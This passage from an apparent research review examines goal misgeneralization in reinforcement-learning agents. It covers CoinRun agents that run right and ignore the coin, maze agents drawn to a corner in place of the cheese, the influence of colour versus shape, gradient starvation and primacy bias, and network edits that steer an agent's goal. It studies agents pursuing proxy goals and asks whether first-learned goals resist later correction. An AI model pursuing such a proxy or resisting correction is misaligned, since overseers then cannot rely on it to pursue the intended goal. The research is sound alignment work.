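| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |
| Blue line | nothing | nothing | line |

In training, an agent could find the yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both. An agent that uses only green can't see a red line, so when offered a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem. When offered a green line and a yellow gem, it can see both, and the green line looks exactly like the training target.

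Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the misgeneralization happens mostly through colour, which is true in the sense that colour determines which objects an agent can detect. But in the green channel, a green line and a yellow gem are equally bright and differ only in their outlines, so an agent that uses this channel and reliably picks the line must be responding to its shape or size. The same agent would appear to prefer colour when tested with a red line and shape when tested with a green one. The original choice between a yellow gem and a red line therefore can't show whether an agent values colour above shape.

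To test the explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the textured backgrounds, which were not evenly spread across the three channels, with plain black ones and trained another 100 agents. The results for red and green lines became much more alike. When offered a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers of agents preferred each, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference for green lines over red ones accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in preference for the yellow gem over the red line (R² = 0.56), a weaker relationship than they had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about both colour and shape.

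Another result doesn't fit the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so that the target appeared in only one channel. They expected these agents to follow shape, but when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for the gem. The yellow line is identical to the training target in the red channel, so the agents that chose the gem must have used other information. They may have learned that the target contains no green, perhaps because this helps distinguish it from something else in the maze. Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't explain the result.

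They also looked for rare behaviour by training 512 agents to reach a white line and testing each one on 11 pairs of objects. White shows up in all three channels. Some agents were unlike any of the others. One did worse than random movement when both lines were a single pure colour. Two didn't prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored blue. Another had no colour preference and was competent in every test.

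The most informative outlier was the only competent agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The gem had the colour of the training target and the line had its shape, so this again tested colour against shape. If agents generally preferred colour, most of them would have strongly preferred the gem too. Yellow matches white in two of the three colour channels, so most agents could presumably still see the line. Colour seems to beat shape mainly when the change of colour hides the object with the right shape.

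### Salience, chance or a near tie

The change of background is the best evidence for salience in these experiments. It altered how well objects stood out in each channel without altering the task or the reward, and the agents' choices changed with it. Hermann and colleagues did something similar with their circles and squares. However, Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the backgrounds in training and testing together, so the textures may have influenced which channel the agents learned to use, or may only have made some objects harder to see in the test. Training agents on one kind of background and testing them on the other would separate the two effects.

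Salience might explain even the differences between seeds, which look like chance because the procedure was otherwise identical. Different initial weights might make red slightly easier to extract in one network and green in another. To check this with Hermann and Lampinen's method, an experimenter could measure how easily each channel can be read from every untrained network, predict each agent's preference from that, and then train the agents. If the predictions failed, the outcome would depend on something later in training, such as the order in which the agent encountered its levels.

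A simplicity theorist can explain the same results. "Go to the thing that shows up in red" and "go to the thing that shows up in green" are equally long, so by the formula in the previous section the odds between them should be about even, and on black backgrounds they were. The agents that used both channels fit this explanation slightly less well if a rule that mentions two channels is longer than a rule that mentions one. Whether it is longer depends on the language used to describe the rules. A convolutional filter takes in all three channels by default, and ignoring one of them may require setting the weights more precisely.

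So the experiments with coloured lines and gems show that an agent's goal can depend on low-level details of its input and on the random seed, but they don't show that salience is the reason. Ramanauskas and Şimşek add that their maze may have been too uniform for agents to learn any meaningful generalisation, and they expect agents trained on more complex visual tasks to have real preferences between colour and shape.

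### Shape bias in convolutional networks

Other research on convolutional networks seems at first to contradict the idea that colour is the salient cue. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a test that psychologists give to young children. They showed a network a picture of an object and asked which of two others was more like it, one with the same shape or one with the same colour. The network, which had been trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, chose the shape match 68% of the time on photographs from a psychology laboratory and 97% of the time on a set the researchers collected online.

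Random seeds mattered here too. Fifteen networks that differed only in their seeds were almost equally accurate as classifiers, but their preference for shape on the laboratory photographs varied, with an average of 63% and a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. At the start of training the average was 45%, a slight preference for colour. The preference for shape emerged early in training.

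This suggests that the preference comes at least partly from the training data. ImageNet's categories are mostly kinds of object, and shape is usually a better guide to these than colour. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) found that a small trained convolutional network was also much more sensitive to changes in shape than in colour. But Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues showed in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) that a bias towards shape isn't built in. They tested networks on photographic negatives, which keep an object's shape but change its colours. Networks that were about equally accurate on ordinary pictures could differ greatly on the negatives, depending on their data, architecture, initial weights and regularisation (constraints that discourage overfitting).

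Training can change which cue an agent favours. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017) describes agents with convolutional vision that learned the meanings of words in a simulated world. When the researchers taught an agent eight shape words and eight colour words, it tended to assume that a new word referred to colour, in line with Hermann and Lampinen's results. To produce a clear bias towards shape, they had to teach it 20 shape words and no colour words. But even agents that start from random weights don't always favour colour, since Brown and Young found that shape usually outweighed colour in their maze agents.

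Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. Many researchers concluded from such pictures that convolutional networks rely on texture and largely ignore shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They point out that texture covered the whole of each test picture, including the background, which gave it an unfair advantage over shape. They also argue that when cues conflict, a network may follow one because it is more noticeable, even if the network relies more on another in ordinary pictures.

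To measure reliance directly, they removed one kind of information at a time and recorded how much accuracy a network kept. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into small pieces and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. The same architecture kept 62% after shuffling when trained with a modern procedure, so the training method as well as the architecture affects which cues a network depends on.

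The same criticism applies to the gem and the line. Langosco and colleagues put the two cues in conflict to see which one won, but in their version the gem stayed visible far more often than the line when the picture was shrunk. An agent that picks the gem may still have learned the line's shape, since a network can represent a cue well without acting on it. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a linear classifier could recover an object's shape from the convolutional layers of a texture-biased network with 78% accuracy, compared with 66% for its texture.

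Whether colour is more salient than shape depends on the network, what it has learned before, how large the objects are and what surrounds them, so no general ranking of the two can predict an agent's goal. The salience account can still make predictions, but only after someone has measured how salient the cues are in that particular network and game.

### Running right without a cue

The account easily explains why the CoinRun agent ignored the small coin, but it's harder to explain why the agent moved right instead, because moving right doesn't seem to require any cue.

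The tall wall at the end of each training level is the obvious candidate for the most noticeable cue. It covers many more pixels than the coin, so the experiments with circles and squares suggest that a network would learn it first. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's value estimates fit this idea quite well. They were highest at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. But the actor's behavior did not fit. When the experimenters made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right every time it got there. An agent seeking the wall should have stopped or turned back.

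A defender of salience might answer that a constant preference for one action is the most available thing to a network. A policy network can usually add a fixed amount to each action's score whatever is on the screen, so it can favour "right" without extracting anything from the picture, even in frames that show neither the coin nor the wall. This may well be part of the true explanation. But it changes the meaning of salience from how easily a network extracts a cue to how easily it produces a behaviour. In CoinRun, that makes salience hard to tell apart from the simplicity explanation that jbkjr and Langosco proposed in 2021, though whether salience is a form of simplicity in general is a wider question.

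A more useful response would be to test the account's prediction by making the coin larger or brighter in training. The coin would stay at the right-hand end of every level, so the levels still wouldn't distinguish seeking the coin from going right. If salience matters, the share of agents that seek the coin should rise as the coin becomes more prominent. If that share stayed near zero even with a coin as large as the wall, the account would explain little about this game.

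The cheese maze is a further difficulty, because the agent went to a location instead of a distinctive object, although convolutional networks tend to find location harder to use. Shrinking the picture may partly explain this. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked how often lines and gems disappeared, but not cheese. If the cheese also vanished in many of the larger training mazes, an agent could not have found it by sight there, and going to the corner would have been the only reliable way to earn the reward. Counting the training levels in which any of the cheese survives the shrinking would show whether this explanation is plausible.

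## The case that the first goal learned persists

A commenter on the 2022 forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggested looking at the order of learning, writing that it "might be better to think about kinetics rather than energetics". In chemistry, energetics concerns which product of a reaction is most stable, and kinetics concerns which one forms fastest. If the reaction stops early, most of what is left can be the fast-forming product, even if another would have been more stable. The simplicity account resembles energetics because it ranks finished policies and ignores how training reaches them. The commenter wanted to know what makes the gradients towards one rule of thumb stronger than those towards another when training begins.

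Applied to goals, the idea is that the first behaviour to earn reward tends to last. It determines what the agent experiences next, and once it earns reward reliably, there is little pressure to learn anything else. A behaviour may be learned early because it is simple or because it follows a salient cue, in which case all three accounts make the same prediction. Their predictions differ when something else decides the order, such as where the agent starts in a level or which of two tasks it trained on first.

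### A head start in CoinRun

When an untrained CoinRun agent reaches the coin by chance, the actions in that run tend to get a positive advantage, and a large share of them are moves or jumps to the right. The update makes the agent go right slightly more often, so the next batch of experience contains more successful runs. PPO learns only from the agent's recent actions, so a behaviour that is already common gets the most training.

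Steering towards the coin has no such head start. The network needs experience with the coin on screen to learn it, and in longer levels the coin comes into view only near the end. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a random policy explores only situations close to where it starts. Much of the coin agent's early experience therefore comes from the left part of the level, where the coin is often out of view.

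Once the agent reaches the coin regularly, each success changes the policy less. Suppose the agent succeeds in a share p of its episodes and the critic's estimate is accurate. Ignoring discounting, a success then has an advantage of about 10 × (1 − p) at the start of the episode, which is 9 when p is 0.1 but only 0.1 when p is 0.99. The other factor in the update, ∇ log π(a | s), also shrinks. In the usual kind of policy network, its effect on the score of the chosen action is proportional to 1 − π(a | s), which falls from 0.8 to 0.05 as the probability of going right rises from 0.2 to 0.95. Together, the two changes make the effect of a successful step on that score more than a thousand times smaller.

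Many PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, which undoes part of this effect. But rescaling can't change which episodes count as failures. An agent that runs right fails when it hits a saw or an enemy, and it learns to jump better from those failures. Because it never fails by missing the coin, it doesn't learn from failure to look for one.

### How one feature starves another

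Researchers call the general effect gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the term, considers a network that learns from two features, one present in every example and the other in only some. The more frequent feature soon accounts for most of the correct answers, which reduces the gradient for the rarer one, so the network learns it more slowly.

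*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) studies features that differ in strength. In its simplest demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units sorts points on a plane into two classes. When no straight line separated the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. Shifting the points slightly, so that a straight line just fits between the classes, made the network use the horizontal position alone. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation all failed to make it use the vertical position too.

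The cause is the shape of the loss function. For one example, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−m))

where m is the network's score in favour of the correct class. The slope of this function, which sets how hard the example pushes on the weights, has size 1 / (1 + e^m). That is 0.5 when m is 0 and about 0.007 when m is 5. Once the horizontal position has brought an example to a score of 5, the example pushes about 75 times less hard than it did at the start, and this applies to every weight, including those that could have picked up the vertical position.

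For a very wide network with two coupled features, Pezeshki and colleagues prove that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one, even though the weaker one hasn't changed. As a remedy, they propose penalising large outputs instead of large weights. This keeps the scores from growing so high that the examples stop contributing to training, and a network trained this way learned the curved boundary. If starvation keeps a coin agent from learning about coins, a similar penalty on its action scores should produce more coin-seeking agents trained on the same levels.

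These results concern classifiers, and the theorem depends on their loss function. Still, frequency and strength both plausibly favour running right. If a successful run takes 100 steps and the coin is visible in the last 15, the agent can practise going right in all 100 steps but steering by the coin in only 15. The imbalance is greater when an agent that is still unskilled earns reward more often from a proxy than from the intended behaviour, as may have happened with an agent that learned to hoard keys instead of opening chests.

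Gradient starvation explains why a network doesn't learn a second cue while the first is sufficient. Once the first cue starts to produce errors, those errors restore the gradient, so starvation alone doesn't imply that the first cue will survive. That claim also requires evidence that early learning is hard to undo.

### The primacy bias

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) define the primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. They found that the damage can be very hard to undo. In one experiment, they trained a simulated four-legged robot with Soft Actor-Critic, a method that stores past experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. After the agent had collected 100 data points, they updated its networks 100,000 times on those points and then resumed normal training.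 The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

Nikishin and colleagues took an agent that was failing because it made nine updates per step, and gave its stored experience to a new agent with random weights. They wanted to check whether poor data was also to blame, since a bad agent collects bad experience. The new agent learned quickly and approached the best possible performance, which showed that the experience was adequate but the old network could no longer learn from it.

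They therefore tried reinitialising some or all of an agent's layers at intervals while keeping the replay buffer. Across a set of simulated control tasks, this raised Soft Actor-Critic's average score from 501 to 656, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results. But *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) reports that old experience continues to dominate what an agent samples from its buffer, so even an agent that has been reset several times can overfit to early data.

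The coin and maze agents were trained with PPO, which has no such buffer and discards each batch after a few updates. Any early influence on them must therefore survive in their weights or in the experience they later collect. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) show that weights alone can carry such an influence under PPO. They trained agents in ten rounds, often with 100 new levels each time, and compared a network that kept its weights between rounds with one that started each round with fresh weights. In CoinRun and a simple grid game, the network that kept its weights did worse by the end, even when every round's levels came from the same generator. Reinitialising only the final layer didn't fix the problem. Methods that continually pulled all the weights back towards their initial values worked better.

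Those agents lost some of their ability to earn reward, whereas the coin agent earned reward very well. Igl and colleagues describe an effect that fits the coin agent better. They trained image classifiers for 2,500 passes through the data but altered the data during the first 1,000, for example by giving many images wrong labels. The networks recovered almost completely on the training images but were permanently worse on new ones. Igl and colleagues think the networks reused features learned early in training, called legacy features, that were good enough to keep.

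They tested this by varying how useful the early features were. When a classifier built on the early features alone got only about 30% of new images right, the early training did little lasting harm. When it got about 60% right, the harm was much greater. So a network discards useless early features and keeps mediocre ones. "Run right" would be an extreme case of a feature worth keeping, because it works perfectly in training.

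As a remedy, Igl and colleagues also periodically trained a fresh network to imitate the current PPO agent, then continued training the copy. On average over six Procgen games, which did not include CoinRun, the copies did better on new levels. In Climber, they improved on new levels without improving on the training levels. The same procedure would be a good way to test whether clumsy early experience explains why the coin agent runs right. A copy learns from skilled play from its first update, so it sees coins from the beginning. If copies still ran right as often as the originals, that early experience would not be needed to explain the behaviour.

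Similar effects appear in more recent systems. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, a common way of training language models to reason, in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. In a small version of the problem, they first trained a network on handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then rewarded it for correct answers. The more uneven the initial data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits. Rewarding it mainly on rare digits helped at first, but with prolonged training the network began to forget the common ones. So what a network learns first can slow later learning, but it can still be lost.

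Researchers also disagree about why networks become harder to train. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) report that many of the proposed causes have counterexamples. They studied PPO agents with continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, and proved that under certain conditions the gradients grow as the agent's actions become less random. CoinRun has a small set of separate actions, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly, but the result is a reason not to assume that confident agents always have weak gradients.

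None of these studies recorded which goal an agent pursued, only how well it scored.

### Twelve objects and two stages of training

Brown and Young did record goals. Their mazes were 8 by 8 squares, and each square had a 20% chance of being a wall. Each maze in the main analysis contained one object, which was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring (12 possible objects). The agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. Colour and shape identified the object equally well, so training did not determine which the agent should value.

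Brown and Young trained 12 agents for 3 million steps, each on a different object. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on one of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all. For the modelling, they added 190 agents that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

Brown and Young tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that no agent had trained to reach. For each pair they ran 100 episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any. An agent could have chosen inconsistently, because it had never had to choose between two rewarded objects in training. To measure consistency, they used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly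 predicted which object the agent reached first more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

Shape generally influenced what single-stage agents sought more than colour did. Crosses had the most influence and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least. But which feature had more influence depended on the training object. An agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, whereas one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red things.

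On average, agents trained in two stages kept their preferences from the first stage after the second. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although it had spent its last 3 million steps in mazes that contained neither. Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed only in whether the first object had a particular colour or shape. Agents whose first object lacked it valued it much less.

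When the two objects had a feature in common, the agent learned less about the new one. An agent whose target changed from a red diamond to a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. The training curves suggest that the agent had little to learn from because it was already earning reward. An agent's reward usually dropped when its target changed and then recovered, but with some pairs of targets it didn't drop, because the agent already sought something that the new target had. Gradient starvation would predict little learning in such cases.

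### Training as repeated projection

Brown and Young's model, called latent policy gradients, reproduces these patterns with few numbers. It describes an agent by a list w of ten latent variables, one for each colour and shape in the tests. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

where φ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the object's colour and shape. S is the saliency matrix, a table of numbers that controls how strongly training affects each feature and how far training on one feature spills over to another. An object's value is thus the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. In a maze with one object, the modelled agent reaches it with probability σ(v) = e^v / (1 + e^v).

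The model simulates training by adjusting w to raise this probability, with a bonus for randomness whose size is τ. The direction and size of each adjustment are given by

(1 − τv) × σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)) × Sᵀφ

The last factor, Sᵀφ, is a fixed direction that depends on the target's features. The first factor falls to zero when v reaches 1/τ, so training stops there, whichever features produce that value. The settings of w that give the target a value of 1/τ form a flat surface, and training projects w onto it, meaning that it moves w to the nearest point on the surface. A second stage then projects w from that point onto the surface for the second target.

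A small example shows why the order of training can matter. Suppose S has no spillover, every feature starts at zero, and training stops when the target's value reaches 6. Suppose also that crosses gain value twice as fast as red or diamonds. In the fitted model, they gain about twice as fast as red and two and a half times as fast as diamonds. Training on a red diamond then gives 3 to red and 3 to diamonds. If a red cross comes next, it starts at 3 because it is red, and the 3 it still needs is split into 1 for red and 2 for crosses. The table also shows the reverse order.

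| Training | Value of red | Value of diamonds | Value of crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Two agents train on the same two targets, a red diamond and a red cross, but in opposite orders. When offered a blue diamond and a blue cross, the agent that started with the diamond prefers the diamond by 3 to 2, and the agent that started with the cross prefers the cross by 4 to 2. If the diamond target is blue instead of red, the two targets share no feature and the order makes no difference. Blue and diamond each end at 3, red at 2 and cross at 4.

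This matches what Brown and Young observed. When two targets shared a feature, agents often valued crosses much less if the cross came second. The order had no strong effect when the targets shared no features.

Brown and Young note that the model closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, which predicts blocking and overshadowing. In blocking, an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone later added to the light. In overshadowing, the light and tone appear together from the start, and the animal responds mostly to the more noticeable one. The two-stage agents show blocking. CoinRun looks more like overshadowing, because the coin and the right-hand end were together from the first level. Blocking could occur there only if the agent learned to go right well before it learned anything about coins. That is plausible for a random agent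 that starts at the far left, but nothing in Brown and Young's mazes corresponds to it.

### How much does order matter?

Brown and Young compared their model with simpler versions. One treated the stages as simultaneous, and another used only the last stage. The table gives each model's average error in predicting agents' choices.

| Model | Error on held-out training histories | Error on two-stage agents, fitted to single-stage agents |
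|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores order | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Uses last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

An agent's history matters, since the model that leaves out the first stage does much worse. But on held-out histories, including the order of the stages barely improves the model. The full model's advantage there is smaller than the standard error of either model's score, and Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for a fairly small part of the variation in preferences.

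Averaging understates the order effect where it occurs. Of the 96 two-stage agents in the main analysis, 48 trained on two objects with nothing in common and 8 trained on the same object twice, so the order should matter much for only the other 40. Many of the test pairs also involve colours and shapes that a given agent never trained on. The full model may understate order effects too, as Brown and Young acknowledge. The worked example uses a stopping value of 6 to keep the numbers whole, but the fitted value is about 1.4. With the fitted value, the diamond-first agent would pick the blue diamond in 56% of the episodes in which it reached either object, and the cross-first agent in 38%. That difference is noticeable, but far from the coin agent's near-total preference for running right.

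There is also little direct evidence on the effect of training order. Only six pairs of agents trained on a cross and another shape of the same colour in opposite orders, and each agent had a single random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change an agent's apparent preference, so a difference between two agents is weak evidence that order matters. The evidence that first-stage preferences persist is more reliable because it comes from averages over many training histories.

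Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the strict version of the simplicity account. Its formula, P(f | S), depends on which levels are in the training set and not on their order, so reversing the stages should make no difference. It doesn't help to assume that an agent in the second stage only has to fit the second set of levels, because then the first stage should have no effect, and it clearly had one.

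However, persistence in these mazes does not show resistance to correction. Apart from the eight agents that trained on the same object twice, no two-stage agent in the main analysis met its first object again in the second stage, so an agent that still valued blue diamonds lost no reward by doing so. Two-stage training also changes the data as well as the order, because only one target exists in the first stage and only the other in the second. The coin agent trained on one kind of level throughout, so any order in its learning came from its own progress.

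An experimenter could isolate the effect of training order in CoinRun by giving two groups of agents exactly the same levels, including a few with the coin in a random place. One group would get those few levels early in training, once its agents could survive them, and the other would get them at the end. If first goals persist, the early group should contain more coin-seekers. If the late group contained more, the most recent training would matter more than the earliest.

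## Which goal did the coin and maze agents adopt?

Scoring the three explanations requires knowing which goals the agents adopted. "Run right" and "go to the corner" are descriptions that observers chose after watching videos, and other descriptions fit much of the same behaviour. Experimenters have tested the alternatives by altering levels, counting how often agents pick up a misplaced coin, and editing the agents' networks.

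### Four candidates in CoinRun

The CoinRun policy might move right whenever it can, head for the wall at the end of the level, head for the coin, or combine a strong tendency to go right with a weak attraction to the coin. All four policies would behave the same way on a training level. The table shows what each would do in three tests, and the last row shows what trained agents did.

| Policy | Coin in a random place | Permeable end wall | Coin behind an agent at the end wall |
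|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | Collects the coin only if it is on the way | Goes through | Keeps pushing right |
| Reach the wall | Collects the coin only if it is on the way | Stops or turns back | Stays at the wall |
| Reach the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes wherever the coin is | Turns back |
| Mostly right, weakly the coin | Makes small detours for the coin | Goes through | Might turn back |
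| Trained agents | Usually ignored the coin | Went through, 114 times out of 114 | Kept jumping at the wall |

The end wall became a serious candidate for the agent's goal because the critic's estimates were highest at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was in view. Langosco and colleagues found this using 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels. They also mapped how strongly each pixel affected the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin in the resulting maps, although they note that the maps can't rule out some influence from the coin.

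With a permeable end wall, the critic's value estimate in a typical episode peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, and then fell as the agent continued through it. The agent passed through all 114 times it reached the wall, so the true rate of stopping there is probably below 3%. The wall is therefore a poor candidate for the policy's goal, despite the critic's high estimates near it.

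Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases. The two share a convolutional network, so they work from the same visual features, but they have different tasks, which may be enough to explain why they differ. The critic estimates future reward. In these experiments a reward 100 steps away counts for about 10% less than an immediate one, and an agent early in a level may die before reaching it. An accurate estimate must therefore rise as the agent nears the end of the level, and a tall wall is a good sign that the end is near. The actor doesn't need this cue, because going right is nearly always correct.

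In 2021, jbkjr and Langosco described the agent's goal as reaching the far right-hand edge of the level. The permeable wall doesn't distinguish that goal from moving right. A level whose route doubled back to the left would distinguish them, because an agent trying to reach the edge would follow the route, while one that only favoured moving right would get stuck.

### Does the coin matter at all?

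A randomly placed coin is often on the way to the end, so an agent that ignores coins will still collect many. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent as Langosco and colleagues had and ran it on 50,000 new levels with the coin in a random place. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the levels. A simple script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%.

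If the script played as many levels as the agent, the gap of 3.6 percentage points is more than eleven times its standard error, which is too large to be luck. But the script can't dodge, so it runs into monsters and gets stuck where a trained agent would not, and each time it loses the chance to hit a coin further on. Armstrong and colleagues think this accounts for the gap. They also show an episode in which the coin lies in plain view behind the agent while it jumps repeatedly at the right-hand wall.

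They then trained an agent to seek the coin, and it collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. The ordinary agent's score is less than a quarter of the way from the script's score to this one. The coin-seeking agent was trained with a proprietary method from Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, and the paper's purpose was to demonstrate that method, so the comparison calls for some caution. This doesn't affect the script's score.

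A better control would be an agent with the same skills as the trained one but unable to see the coin. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often, even when every coin in training had been at the end of the level, which hints at a slight attraction to the coin. Armstrong and colleagues note that their own score is quite different from the earlier one and that the two papers used different baselines, so the size of any attraction is unsettled.

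Evidence from inside the networks suggests the opposite. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. When the method for deciding when to ask relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the internal state "does not represent the coin at all".

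jbkjr and Langosco had a less clear-cut result with a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and published. On ordinary levels, one of its visual features clearly detected coins, and the critic appeared to give the coin positive value. Once the coin had moved, the value generally disappeared, and no feature picked out coins regardless of their surroundings. This agent ran past misplaced coins too. A network that had learned to recognise a coin beside a wall, but not a coin by itself, would produce this pattern.

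Jacob Hilton pointed out two weaknesses in a comment under their post. The published agent had trained on an older version of CoinRun that looks slightly different, so the test levels were less familiar to it than the experimenters may have realised. Their method also displayed only the most important features on the altered levels, so it could have missed a weak response to coins. Hilton still had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. "Move right" is the best short description of the policy, and any attraction to the coin is weak.

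### A maze agent that usually finds the cheese

The maze evidence is harder to summarise because Langosco and colleagues trained 15 agents. The first was trained with the cheese always in the top-right square, the second with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 2 by 2 squares, and so on up to 15 by 15. The wider the region, the more often the agent found cheese outside it. Most of what researchers know about how these agents work internally comes from the fifth, whose behaviour TurnTrout had asked readers to predict.

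For *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran this agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. If the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner separate, they do so at a single square, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese inside the 5 by 5 training region, which left 5,239 runs.

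The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so it clearly doesn't ignore cheese. In many of the other runs, it went to the corner.

Mini and colleagues then tested 11 features of a maze as predictors of the outcome and settled on three distances. A statistical model using these three predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, whereas always guessing "cheese" would be right in 71.4%. The model therefore makes a little over a third fewer errors. Some errors are unavoidable because the agent picks its moves at random from the policy's probabilities. The table gives the model's accuracy with each distance left out in turn.

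| Distance left out | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Cheese to top-right corner, in a straight line | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | 81.7% |

In each case, a greater distance made the agent less likely to reach the cheese. The effect of the number of steps is expected, because a reward that takes longer to reach is worth slightly less. The most important distance is the one between the cheese and where it used to be in training. The agent pursues cheese more readily when this distance is short, even though it has nothing to do with the effort of getting to the cheese.

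An agent that wanted only to reach the cheese quickly would ignore the straight-line distance to it, since a mouse can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues infer that the sight of nearby cheese triggers the pursuit. The effect of straight-line distance is the least secure of the three results. That distance is strongly correlated with the number of steps (0.89), so their effects are difficult to separate. Mini and colleagues also fitted the model to 13 of the 15 networks. Straight-line distance had no effect in three of them and a slight effect in the opposite direction in a fourth, while the effect of the distance from the cheese to the corner was in the same direction in all 13.

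In some mazes the agent goes to neither the cheese nor the corner, so those two goals don't fully describe its behavior. The team's earlier forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (TurnTrout, peligrietzer and colleagues, 2023), says that they had expected those two goals and at first dismissed everything else as exceptions, but later considered this a mistake. In one of their mazes, the agent gets within three squares of the cheese and then leaves for the top right.

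### Cheese-tracking channels

A convolutional layer turns the picture into a stack of grids called channels, and the numbers in each grid show where the layer has detected a particular pattern. About halfway through, the maze network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high values wherever the cheese was. When they moved the cheese, the high values moved with it.

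To test whether the network uses this information, they ran it on one maze but replaced the 11 channels' values with those from a second maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, a swap between mazes with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. In 200 mazes, such a swap changed the most likely move at the decision square 11% of the time, compared with 40% when the second maze had its cheese somewhere else. The channels therefore influence the agent mostly through the position of the cheese, but they seem to carry something else as well.

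A broader measure gave a weaker result. For the cheese-tracking channels, swaps from mazes with the same cheese position changed the action probabilities by 0.88%, averaged over every square in 30 mazes, and swaps from random mazes changed them by 1.26%. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. So the cheese's position made a modest difference for the cheese-tracking channels and not for the others, though averaging over all squares may obscure large changes at the few where the agent has a real choice.

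Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11, to a high value, as if the cheese were at a chosen spot in the maze. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for spots near the route from the starting corner to the top right and often failed elsewhere. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese's location.

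They could also weaken the agent's attraction to the cheese. They recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, took the difference, and subtracted it at every later step. The agent then mostly behaved as though there were no cheese and headed for the top right. Adding the difference instead had no effect, perhaps because the network already detected the cheese well.

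A reader of the forum post asked why its writers treated channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation when it might only record a belief about where the cheese is. They replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant whatever part of the computation draws the agent to a location that moves with the cheese, which includes the channel. The reader's objection is reasonable, because a network could track the cheese for some purpose other than reaching it. But when the writers edited channel 55 to mark a false location, the agent walked there, so later layers must use the recorded position as a destination.

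### The attraction to the corner

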